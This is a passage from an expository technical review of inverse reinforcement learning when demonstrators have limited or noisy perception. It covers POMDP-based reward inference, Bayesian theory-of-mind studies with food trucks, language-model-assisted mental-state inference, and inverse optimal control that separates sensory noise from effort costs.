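The method maximises causal entropy rather than margins. Causal entropy measures how unpredictable each action is given only what has happened up to that point. Among policies that collect as much reward as the demonstrations, the method chooses the one with the most causal entropy, to add as few assumptions as possible beyond that match. This allows for demonstrators who don't always take the best action. The learner alternates between finding the policy with the highest sum of reward and causal entropy under the current weights, and updating those weights. It lowers the weight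 of any feature that the policy collects more of than the demonstrator did, and raises the weight of any feature that it collects less of.

Finding the policy is the hard part. Let μ(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s, ν(s,a) the discounted number of times the agent takes action a there, and σ(a|o) the probability that it takes a after observation o. The policy has to satisfy

ν(s,a) = μ(s) Σ_o O(o|s) σ(a|o)

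This equation forces the agent to act the same way in states it can't tell apart. It multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, which makes the problem nonconvex, so a search can stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. The same problem in an MDP is convex because the policy can treat every state differently.

The algorithm replaces the product with a linear approximation around the current policy, then solves the resulting linear programme. Each action probability may change only by a limited factor, because the approximation is poor far from the current policy. The algorithm then computes the exact visit counts for the new policy. If the objective has improved, it keeps the new policy and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise it discards the new policy and allows a smaller change. The procedure converges to a local optimum. To give the agent a memory,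 the algorithm adds memory states to the POMDP and solves the larger problem in the same way.

Djeumou and colleagues compared this solver with SARSOP, a leading POMDP solver, on problems where the reward was known. SARSOP did better on a small maze, where it earned 47.8 in a quarter of a second and the new solver earned 46.3 with ten memory states. On a pursuit problem with 36,361 states, the new solver found a good policy within the one-hour limit and SARSOP found none.

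The user can also add a task specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, eventually or never happen. In the maze, for example, the policy had to avoid the trap cells with a probability of at least 0.9. One demonstrator saw the whole maze, while the learner's policy could use only the walls next to it. Performance was lower when learning from this demonstrator than from one with limited sight, by 57% for a policy without memory and 18% for one with memory, but it hardly fell when the specification was added.

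In the robot simulation, a person drove a vehicle by remote control through a virtual village ten times. The person preferred roads to grass and grass to gravel, but often drove over gravel anyway. The learner's robot could see four grid cells in each direction and classified terrain correctly 90% of the time. The robot avoided gravel only when it was given a specification requiring it to stay off gravel until it reached the goal.

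Much of this improvement comes from telling the learner the answer, since the specification prohibited gravel, which carried by far the largest penalty in the reward that Djeumou and colleagues used for scoring. Using such prior knowledge is sensible when someone has it, but the improvement is little evidence that the learner can recover the preferences of a demonstrator who sees more than it does. The belief model doesn't help with such a demonstrator, because the learner builds its beliefs from limited observations, while the demonstrator in the maze saw everything. That demonstrator walks confidently past junctions where a partly sighted agent ought to hesitate, and the learner has to explain this confidence some other way.

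Two works from 2025 develop the idea differently. One chapter of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* deals with stopping problems, in which an agent gathers evidence until it is ready to decide, as in a single round of Tiger. This restriction means its algorithms need neither the agent's observation function nor a POMDP solver. *RLAF* learns from rankings of pairs of trajectories and lets the reward depend on the belief as well as the visible state and action, with an optional bonus for gaining information. Such a reward could help an agent learn to explore, but it is riskier as an account of someone's motives, because it can again represent listening as something the agent likes for its own sake.

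### What the learner must be given

Choi and Kim quote Stuart Russell's original 1998 definition of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner is given, among other things, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. Belief-based methods that work from trajectories generally need a record of what the demonstrator observed, along with the transition probabilities, the observation function, and the demonstrator's initial belief. Some methods estimate part of this information from behaviour. For example, Makino (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, assumes that the expert knows the true model and acts optimally, and uses the expert's choices to improve an uncertain estimate of that model.

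In an engineered system, a designer with access to the true states can estimate the transition and observation probabilities by counting, as Choi and Kim point out. This is harder to do for a driver's eyesight or a doctor's judgement of how ill a patient looks.

Errors in these inputs cause errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a learner watches the Tiger agent listen twice and knows the rewards for listening and for opening the safe door, but mistakenly believes that listening is 99% accurate. At that accuracy, the agent would have little reason to listen again after one growl unless the penalty for opening the tiger's door were very large. The learner must therefore infer a penalty of at least 478, when the true penalty is 100.

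A wrong assumption about the agent's initial belief can do more damage. Suppose someone tells the agent where the tiger is before each round, so it opens the safe door at once. A learner that assumes the agent starts at 50:50 can explain this only by concluding that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is at most about 4.4. Because the tip is a private observation, the learner mistakes a cautious agent for a reckless one. If the learner could also see which door hid the tiger, the agent's perfect record would give the learner good reason to doubt the 50:50 assumption. In practice the learner often can't see the hidden fact, just as the learner in the driving example can't see the pedestrian.

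### When nobody recorded the observations

If the learner knows the sensor but has no record of the observations, through gaze tracking for instance, it can consider every sequence that the demonstrator might have received. Let b_t be the belief that a particular sequence would have produced by time t, and let π_R be the policy of a demonstrator with reward R. If the learner has recorded the true states, the likelihood of the actions is

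P(actions | states, R) ∝ Σ_{o₁…o_T} Π_t O(o_t|s_t) π_R(a_t|b_t)

Each term in the sum is the probability of one sequence of observations multiplied by the probability that the demonstrator would have acted as it did after receiving them. The learner gives a higher score to rewards that make the total larger. If the states are missing too, the learner must also sum over them, weighted by the initial-state and transition probabilities.

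For example, suppose the learner sees the Tiger agent listen twice and open the right-hand door, but doesn't hear the growls. Under the true reward and the optimal policy, only one of the four possible pairs of growls leads to this choice, so a learner that assumes both can infer that the agent heard two growls on the left. If the tiger is on the left, that pair has probability 0.85² ≈ 0.72, which is also the likelihood of the actions because the other three pairs contribute nothing.

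The evidence becomes stronger over many rounds. An agent with the true reward opens a door after two listens in about 75% of rounds and after four in 19%, but never after an odd number, because it waits until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. An agent that listened for pleasure and stopped at random would often stop after one or three listens. So the behaviour can support the belief model even when the learner has no record of what the agent heard.

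The difficulty is the number of possible observation sequences, which is kᵀ for k possible observations and T steps. A 20-step Tiger recording has about a million. A 300-step Heaven/Hell recording, with 11 possible observations, has around 10³¹², although most of these are impossible. The learner can reduce the work by merging sequences that lead to the same belief. In Tiger, the belief depends only on how many more times the demonstrator has heard the tiger on one side than the other, so the learner needs to track just five beliefs at each step. When fewer sequences can be merged, it has to approximate the sum over sequences, such as by sampling them at random. It also has to solve a new POMDP for every reward it tries, as before.

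For the driver who brakes for pedestrians, the sum has only two terms on each pass. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, then

P(brake) = p × P(brake | pedestrian) + (1 − p) × P(brake | no pedestrian)

Suppose the learner knows that p is 0.5 beside a van and 0.02 elsewhere, and assumes that the driver doesn't care about vans as such. Then the only explanation for the recorded braking rates of 50% and 2% is that the driver always brakes for pedestrians and never otherwise. If the learner instead believes that p is 0.3 beside a van, it concludes that the driver also brakes at least 29% of the time when passing a van with no pedestrian there. The learner can't correct that belief from the recording, which contains no pedestrians.

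## Inferring beliefs and desires together from actions

A learner that doesn't know what the demonstrator believed at the start can infer that belief along with the reward. People seem to do this all the time. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The natural guess is that he wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed and wanted the book badly enough to come anyway. If he arrives after hours carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he probably knows the library is closed and has come to use the returns box.

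Baker and colleagues call inferring beliefs and desires together "fundamentally ill-posed", because many combinations of the two explain the same walk, and a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. People still reach a conclusion, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and the hope is that a machine could do so in the same way. Bayesian theory of mind is a mathematical model of this ability. In terms of inverse reinforcement learning, the model's observer is the learner, and the agent's desires are its reward function.

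### From the world to an action and back

The model assumes that the state of the world determines what the agent perceives, that the agent updates its beliefs on what it perceives, and that it then acts on its beliefs and desires. For a single action a, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, reverse this chain with Bayes' rule:

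P(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s)

The last factor is the observer's prior, which gives the probability of each combination of initial belief b₀, reward function R and world state s before the agent acts. P(o|s) is the observation function, which depends on line of sight for someone walking around a campus. P(b₁|o,b₀) is the belief update, and P(a|b₁,R) is the softmax choice rule of an agent that solves a POMDP. For a longer path, the observer repeats these steps for each action. To infer desires alone, the observer sums the probabilities over all possible beliefs and percepts.

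The methods in the previous section require a known initial belief b₀, whereas joint inference requires only a prior over it. If the observer does not know the state of the world s either, it can infer s from the agent's behavior.

### A student looking for lunch

Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck never appears.

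A simplified version with invented distances shows how much of this conclusion follows from the path. Suppose the Korean truck is 5 steps from the office, and the corner from which the student can see the far spot is 10 steps from the office. From the corner, he must walk 5 steps to the far spot or 10 steps back to the Korean truck. Each step lowers his utility by 1, and eating at the Korean, Lebanese or Mexican truck raises it by K, L or M, respectively. Let p be the probability he initially assigns to the Mexican truck being in the far spot.

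Going straight to the Korean truck earns K − 5. If he goes to look, and will turn back unless he finds the Mexican truck, he expects p(M − 15) + (1 − p)(K − 20). Looking is therefore worthwhile only if

p × (M − K + 5) > 15

Because p can't be more than 1, M must exceed K by more than 10. The student also turned back when the Lebanese truck was closer, so K must exceed L by at least 5. If he plans perfectly, his path therefore shows that he prefers Mexican to Korean and Korean to Lebanese.

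His path doesn't establish how strong his preference or belief was. If Mexican food is worth 20 more to him than Korean, he must have given the Mexican truck a probability p above 0.6. If it is worth 100 more, any p above 0.14 is enough. Suppose the observer initially treats differences of 20, 40 and 100 as equally likely, and every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely too. After the observer sees the path, the probability of a difference of 100 rises from 33% to 45%, and the average estimate of p rises from 0.5 to 0.65. From the same path, an observer who already knew that the difference was 20 would estimate p at 0.8, and one who knew that it was 100 would estimate p at 0.57.

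Other paths support other conclusions in the full model:

| What the student does | Likely desires | Likely initial belief |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the Korean truck | Prefers Korean | Unclear |
| Walks round, finds the Lebanese truck and eats there | Prefers Lebanese to Korean | A better truck was behind the building |
| Walks round, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back | Prefers Mexican, then Korean, then Lebanese | The Mexican truck was there |
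| Walks round, finds an empty spot and goes back | Prefers Lebanese or Mexican to Korean, but it is unclear which | One of those two trucks was there |

As in Tiger, the model explains the detour without a reward for looking. If the building had a window closer to the office than the corner is, the model would in some cases predict that the student goes to the window first.

A learner that assumes the student already knew the Lebanese truck was behind the building does badly here, because it has to treat the detour of 15 extra steps as a mistake. It also learns nothing about how much the student likes Mexican food, because in its model nobody looks for a truck that they know is absent.

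### How closely people agree with the model

To test the model, the 2011 study showed 16 people from MIT short animations of such walks. The walks differed in where the student started, which way he went, the shape of the building and whether there were one or two trucks. Shading marked what the student could not see. For each animation, the participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially thought was in the far spot. Animations that stopped partway confused many participants, so the analysis covers only the 54 of the 78 that ran to the end.

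The 2017 paper analyses 73 animations, including the partial ones. It again reports 78 animations and 17 recruits, one of whom the researchers excluded for misunderstanding the instructions, so it is probably a new analysis of the same ratings rather than a replication. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

| Model of the student | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
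|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walks at no cost | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No mental states, only cues from his movement | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model predicted desires much better than the simpler ones, so people seem to take the student's knowledge into account when they judge what he wants. For beliefs, however, a formula based on cues such as whether the student moved towards a truck predicted the ratings about as well as the full model. The formula needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, but the full model's correlation with the belief ratings is still not good evidence by itself that people reason as the model does.

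The 0.91 for desires also rests on fewer than 73 distinct cases, because the 73 animations fall into seven types, such as "looks behind the building and goes back". Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07). People's belief ratings did vary within types, partly in the way the model predicted (0.28).

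### Trucks that the observer cannot see

In the second 2017 experiment, the participants could not see the food carts and had to work out where they were. This is closer to the problem of private observations, because the agent saw something the participants did not. Three carts stood in the north, west and east halls of a building. The researchers told the participants that the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, that A and B might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart.

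On one path, the agent looks into the north hall, walks on until he sees the west hall, then returns and eats in the north. Cart A can't be in the north and open, or he would have stayed there. If C were in the north, he would have had little reason to come back without checking the east hall. The best explanation is that B is in the north, A is in the west but closed, and C is in the east. Most participants gave this answer, which matched the model's output.

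The study used 176 people's ratings of six possible cart arrangements for each of 19 paths. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version with full knowledge and 0.61 for the movement cues, which this time needed 48 fitted weights. This is stronger evidence for the model than the belief ratings in the first experiment. But the participants knew the agent's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that people can infer preferences and hidden carts together. Researchers have used the same method in traffic to infer the presence of a hidden pedestrian from other drivers' behavior.

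### False beliefs and temptation

Demonstrators can also make systematic mistakes. Evans and colleagues added one of these, inconsistency over time, to a model of agents with false beliefs. Their agents divide the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. With k = 1 and one step per day, such an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to it now. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switches to the $100 when day 30 comes. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this switch, while a "naive" one doesn't.

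The agents walk around a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive agent sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to the temptation to eat there. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid passing the doughnut shop. The learner considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent, and calculates how probable each combination is given the route.

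A learner that assumes full knowledge and consistent preferences has few ways to explain these routes. The naive agent ended up at the slightly farther doughnut shop, so the learner concludes that the agent prefers that branch or moves partly at random. It doesn't consider that the agent may not have known about the nearer branch, or may have set out for the café. When the sophisticated agent takes the long way to the café past a closed noodle shop, the learner can only explain the detour as noise.

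Human observers gave different explanations depending on what they knew about the agent's knowledge. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the area and saw earlier trips suggesting that it preferred the café. They found it most plausible that the agent had given in to temptation or avoided it. In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model gave the same result, because temptation explains the routes only if the agent's tastes fall within a narrow range.

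The third experiment tested preferences directly. An agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, by the long route. The model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise. Of 50 people, 27 (54%) judged that the agent preferred the café. That is only two more than an even split, so it is weak evidence that observers generally infer a preference for something other than the more frequent choice. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs standards other than human judgment, since the aim is to help people where human choices may be far from optimal.

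### What carries the inference

These results depend on three things the researchers supplied. The first is a short list of possible explanations. In the 2011 model, each truck could have one of seven values between −20 and 100, and the far spot could hold only one of two trucks or nothing. If the student had gone round the building to look for a friend, the model would still have inferred that the student wanted the Mexican truck.

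The observer was also given the map and what the student could see from each point. If it wrongly assumed that he could see the far spot from his office, it would make the same mistake as the learner that assumes full knowledge. Lines of sight are easy to calculate on a grid with solid walls, but it is much harder to work out what a driver has seen, since the driver may have glanced at a mirror.

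The third is that the agent planned almost rationally. Five of the 78 animations showed routes that made no sense under any combination of belief and desire in the model. These five accounted for most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out. Real demonstrators take such routes too, and a learner can't always tell in advance which ones to leave out. Even when agents are rational, the inferred strength of each belief and desire depends on the prior, as the walk for lunch shows, and proofs confirm that such inference requires a prior.

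### Letting a language model write the model

Researchers used to build these models by hand for each scene. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIRAS, which automates the work. A language model reads a description of the scene and writes a formal list of objects, actions and their effects. It then writes a model of the agent, including the agent's possible goals and what the agent can see, and reads each object's position from the images. A separate program does the Bayesian calculation.

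On the food-truck animations, LIRAS's answers had a correlation with human ratings of 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered the questions directly, reached 0.52 and 0.45. LIRAS used a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and most of its advantage came from explicit calculation. When Ying and colleagues gave Gemini the finished description of the scene and agent and asked it for the answers, the correlations were only 0.03 and 0.19. In several maze games with keys and doors, however, o3 did about as well as LIRAS. Newer language models might also close the gap on the food trucks.

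LIRAS still needs much of what the earlier researchers supplied by hand. It works only with discrete scenes, and someone must specify the rules, including that agents can't walk through buildings.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose the structure of the explanation as well. The language model proposes a few possible values for each mental state and estimates how probable each step from world to action is. The system starts with a simple model of the agent and adds a variable, such as the agent's belief, only if the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation. This saves computation, but relying on certainty is risky when the main danger is leaving something out. For Harold at the library, a model without beliefs would give a very high probability to the explanation that he likes walking to locked buildings. Adding beliefs makes the correct explanation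 possible but the answer less certain, so the rule might reject the addition.

### Testing against known mental states

A high correlation with human observers shows that a model infers beliefs and desires from behaviour much as people do, but not that the inferences are correct. The student in the animations was a moving shape with no beliefs or desires, so there was no right answer to compare with. Ying and colleagues give the lack of a "ground-truth" answer as their reason for scoring similarity to human ratings.

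People and the model could also make the same mistake. Baker and colleagues think people may well plan efficiently when they walk towards food, so people's judgments of one another could be accurate in such cases. They also suggest that people may assume others are rational when those others are not. A model with the same assumption would agree closely with human observers but be wrong about the demonstrator.

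One way to check is to simulate agents whose mental states the researchers set. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 places. Every place was open, but most of the pedestrians wrongly believed that three to five were closed. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,040 walks and the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, then had it infer both from new walks.

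The network recovered preferences far better than beliefs. It identified 76% of the agents' individual beliefs correctly, but always answering "open" would have scored at least 79%. Its F1 score for places the agents believed were closed was 33%. F1 combines the share of those places that the network found with the share of its "closed" answers that were right. Always answering "closed" would have scored roughly 20% to 31%, assuming that the eight sets of beliefs in the data were equally common. The network had therefore learned little about false beliefs, even though it had the correct answers during training, which no real recording of behaviour provides.

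These errors hardly affected its predictions of where an agent was going. A version with no beliefs predicted destinations with an accuracy within one percentage point of the full network's. In this simulation, as with the driver and the vans, accurate predictions were weak evidence that the learner had correctly inferred what the demonstrator knew.

Language models can also make correct decisions despite having wrong beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a table of beliefs and make a choice that depended on them. One small model made 158 correct choices, but its table contained at least one error in 157 of those cases. A choice may depend on only one entry in the table, so these results aren't necessarily inconsistent, but researchers have to check the beliefs separately.

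For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest looking for events that change what people know at a recorded time. If travellers switch routes only after a public announcement that a line is closed, the timing is evidence that their beliefs changed rather than their preferences.

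## Estimating sensory noise, internal models and costs in control tasks

The observer of the food-truck walks knew exactly what the student could see from each point, but neuroscientists who study movement don't know this much about their subjects. When someone reaches for a cup, the eyes locate it with some error, the muscles add more error, and the person may misjudge how the arm will respond. Researchers therefore estimate these errors and misjudgements, along with the reward, from recorded movements. They usually write the reward as a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Both missing the cup and effort add to the cost.

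In most of these experiments a computer generates the scene, so the learner has a record of its true state, while the demonstrator sees only a noisy version. The learner can't see these noisy observations, but it knows what the demonstrator was looking at, unlike the learner in the driving example.

### Playing by the wrong physics

In the video game Lunar Lander, the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A player who underestimates gravity fires the main engine too late and crashes. A learner that assumes the player knows the physics has to conclude that the player doesn't mind crashing, or dislikes using the engine. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead look for the physics under which the player's actions would have made sense.

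Reddy and colleagues assume that the player chooses actions by a softmax rule and that the reward is known. In the usual equation for Q, the long-run value of an action, they use the transition function T that the player believes in. The algorithm searches for a T and a Q that satisfy this equation and make the recorded actions probable. If the player has only ever tried to reach one goal, a useless T can fit the data, one in which every action leads to the best possible next state. They therefore use demonstrations of several tasks with different goals, since one set of beliefs about physics has to explain them all. They can also require that the effect the player expects from each action be one that some action could really have.

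Once the learner has estimated the player's beliefs about the physics, it can infer rewards in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the reward of an agent with mistaken beliefs, but it succeeded when given the estimated beliefs. An algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues write that their algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

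Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each a separate task. The learned physics had a slower game speed than the real game, which is consistent with players underestimating gravity. The researchers used the learned physics to assist the players. Each time a player pressed a control, the system predicted where the player expected the lander to go, then took the action that would bring it closest to there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

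Better landings don't show that the players held the beliefs the algorithm inferred. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would also help someone who understood gravity but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought. They had no independent measure of what the players believed.

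### Inverse rational control

The lander players could see the whole game state, but a navigating animal also has to work out where it is from noisy senses. Inverse rational control allows for both noisy senses and a mistaken model of the world. It assumes that an animal that performs badly may still be choosing the best actions according to its own model. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) introduced an early form for foraging, and Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a version for problems with a fixed list of actions. Kwon, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow extended it to continuous movement in the 2020 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*.

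The method distinguishes two sets of parameters. The experimenter knows φ, which governs the real world. The agent acts according to θ, which the learner has to infer. These parameters cover the agent's subjective rewards, how it thinks the world changes, and how noisy it believes its senses to be.

The obvious way to estimate θ is to guess a value, solve the control problem for it, compare the result with the data and guess again. Rawat and Rust describe an older method that does this, solving the control problem in full at every step. Kwon and colleagues avoid the repeated work by training a single neural network to act well for every θ in a chosen range. The network takes θ and the current belief as inputs, and each training episode uses a new random θ. After training, computing what an agent with a different θ would do takes almost no time.

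To fit θ, the learner starts with a guess and draws 50 sequences of observations that the agent might have received, given the recorded states and actions. It computes the beliefs that each sequence would have produced. It then adjusts θ to increase

Σ_l Σ_t [ln O(o_t|s_t;θ) + ln π(a_t|b_t;θ)]

where l runs over the sampled sequences and t over time steps. The first term is higher when the sampled observations are plausible for an agent with that sensor, and the second is higher when the recorded actions are what the agent would do with those beliefs. The learner draws new sequences with the improved θ and repeats the procedure. It therefore doesn't need a record of the agent's observations.

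Kwon and colleagues tested the method on the "firefly" task. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* describes macaques and people performing this task with a joystick. A target appears briefly at a random place on the ground of a virtual world, and the subject has to steer to where it was and stop there. There are no landmarks, so the subject has to sense its speed from the ground texture streaming past and add up that speed over time to estimate its position. Small errors accumulate as it does so.

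The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent whose true θ they knew. From 500 attempts, each with about 5 to 15 recorded steps, the method recovered parameters that closely matched the true ones. This is a realistic amount of data, since real subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. But the simulated agent was rational in exactly the sense the method assumes, and a real animal may not be.

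Chen, Noel and colleagues have since applied inverse rational control to people in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder* (2026). Autistic participants and a control group navigated in virtual reality to briefly shown targets. The groups differed in their detailed trajectories but not in overall performance. In the fitted models, the differences came partly from how participants weighted sensory evidence and partly from the cost of acting. The autistic participants moved more often and more abruptly, which Chen and colleagues explain by a lower subjective cost of action.

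Earlier models of autism assumed that both groups were trying to minimise the same cost. Under that assumption, the analyst must attribute every difference to something else, such as perception, and so can mistake a preference for a difference in information, which is the reverse of the mistake in the driving example. The new result improves on this, but it also depends on the model containing the right alternatives, because nobody can directly observe a participant's true cost of action.

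### Tracking a belief that nobody recorded

Control engineers call inferring costs from movement "inverse optimal control". Kalman studied it in 1964 for systems without noise. In humans, errors in movement grow with the size of the movement, and errors in judging a stimulus grow with the size of the stimulus. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, included both kinds of noise in the inference.

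Ignoring motor noise that grows with movement size distorts the inferred costs. Suppose a movement of size u has a random error with a standard deviation of m × u. The expected squared error at the target then includes the term m²u², which has the same form as a cost of effort. A clumsy person therefore makes smaller movements, just as a person who dislikes effort does, so a learner that ignores the noise will overestimate the clumsy person's dislike of effort.

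The learner has a record of the true states x but not of the person's observations, muscle commands or beliefs. Schultheis and colleagues have it keep a running estimate of the person's own estimate b, which is the centre of the person's belief. For each guess at the costs, the learner works out the best way to filter observations and to move. It can then predict the next state and the next b from the current ones:

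p(x_{t+1} | x₁…x_t) = ∫∫ p(x_{t+1}, b_{t+1} | x_t, b_t) p(b_t | x₁…x_t) db_t db_{t+1}

The probability of the recorded next state counts towards the likelihood of the guess, and the state also gives the learner information about b. For instance, if the hand drifts off course and the person doesn't correct it, they probably haven't noticed. There are infinitely many possible observation sequences here, but if the learner treats its uncertainty about b as Gaussian, it needs to store only the mean and covariance.

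On simulated arm movements, the method recovered three cost parameters with a root mean squared error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A version without movement-dependent noise had an error of 1.766, and one with constant noise set to the correct average level had an error of 0.702. If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of nearly six and a factor of two, respectively. Schultheis and colleagues also fitted a monkey's reaching movements, and simulations with the fitted costs looked much like the real movements. Throughout, they assumed the noise levels were known and inferred only the costs.

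*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring both. The method also handles systems in which effects are not proportional to causes, such as a jointed arm. It replaces the true equations with straight-line approximations that are accurate close to the recorded path. Because the learner already has that path, each guess requires only one backward calculation to find the controller and one forward calculation to find the likelihood. A complete fit took about 30 seconds to two and a half minutes.

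Straub and colleagues simulated 100 agents on each of four tasks, with 50 trajectories per agent, and estimated four parameters: the cost of control, the cost of still moving at the end, the noise in movement and the noise in observation. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Task | With a model of noisy observation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
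| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

Part of the difference comes from the noise parameters, which methods like the one in the right-hand column were not designed to estimate. Even the better method's estimates are often far off on two of the tasks, although the simulated agents satisfied its assumptions.

### Liking the light or needing it

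In the most relevant test in the 2023 paper, an agent in a dark room with a light on one side wants to reach a target away from the light. The noise in its sense of position has a standard deviation of σ times its horizontal distance from the light, so it walks to the light first to find out where it is, then goes to the target. A learner could easily infer that the agent likes the light. To allow for this inference, Straub and colleagues included a running cost of c times the squared distance from the light, where c is zero for an agent that doesn't like the light.

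For one simulated agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2, their method approximately recovered both values. The comparison method, which had no model of noisy observation, found the target but inferred that the agent liked that side of the room. This is the same mistake as the one about the Tiger agent's listening, and their method avoided it by modelling the sensor.

A larger test in the paper's appendix makes the result look less decisive. Across 100 simulated agents with values of c from 0.01 to 1, the two methods estimated c about equally well. The new method estimated σ fairly accurately while the comparison method failed completely, but the new method's estimates of the target were more variable. So the evidence that modelling the sensor improves estimates of perceptual noise is much stronger than the evidence that it improves estimates of what the agent wants. One reason may be that an agent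 that needs the light for information goes there whether or not it likes the light. In the paper's simulations, adding a liking for the light hardly changed such an agent's path, so the path contains little information about c. Telling the agent its position would help, because an agent that only needed the information would then go directly to the target.

### Noisy eyes or costly effort

A smaller invented example shows exactly how sensing and costs can trade off. A dot appears to the left or right of a cursor, at a distance x that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 cm. A person makes one movement u towards it. They see the dot at y, which is x plus an error with a standard deviation of σ cm, and they choose u to minimise the expected value of (x − u)² + c u². The best movement is

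u = y × 1/(1 + σ²) × 1/(1 + c)

Visual noise makes the movement smaller, because when the dot seems far away, part of that distance is probably error. A penalty on effort also makes the movement smaller, and motor noise may then add further error.

| | Person with noisy eyes | Person who finds effort costly |
|---|---|---|
| Error in seeing, σ | 1 cm | 0 |
| Cost of effort, c | 0 | 1 |
| Error added by the hand | 0 | 0.5 cm |
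| Average share of the distance covered | 50% | 50% |
| Scatter around that average | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Share covered when the dot is clearer | 90% | 50% |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the learner cannot tell the two people apart on the original task, however many trials it records. A learner that ignored effort and hand error would infer σ = 1 for both, although one sees perfectly. The experimenter can distinguish them by making the dot clearer, as the last row shows. If this reduces the first person's visual error to a third of a centimetre, that person covers 90% of the distance, while the other still covers half.

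*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) describes the same mistake in analyses of real tracking data. In these experiments, people follow a drifting target with a mouse. Researchers had estimated how well people could see the target by treating the mouse position as a direct report of where they thought the target was. This gave much larger estimates of perceptual error than traditional tests, in which people must choose between two answers. Straub and Rothkopf added effort, movement error and mistaken beliefs about how the target moves. Their model fitted three published data sets far better, and their simulations confirmed that leaving out effort and movement error inflates the estimate of perceptual error.

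Forced-choice tests measure perception separately, so comparing the tracking estimates with them is a valuable check. In *Correction*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) report that their code had multiplied the forced-choice estimates by √2 instead of dividing by it. The correct values are half as large, so a tracking estimate that had seemed to match is twice the forced-choice value. For at least one of the models, the corrected ratio of tracking to forced-choice estimates averages 2.39 in the five conditions with the most visible targets. Straub and Rothkopf write that their conclusions don't change qualitatively, and the ranking of the models on the tracking data isn't affected. But the independent evidence that the method measures perceptual error on the right scale is weaker than it first appeared.

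The distinction also matters to clinicians. *Study protocol TransTAM* presents the tracking method as a way to measure perception, effort and beliefs in research on emotional disorders from a few minutes of data. It cites evidence that physical effort has a higher subjective cost for people with major depression. A patient who follows the target sluggishly might experience this higher cost, or might not see the target well.

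### What the laboratory supplies

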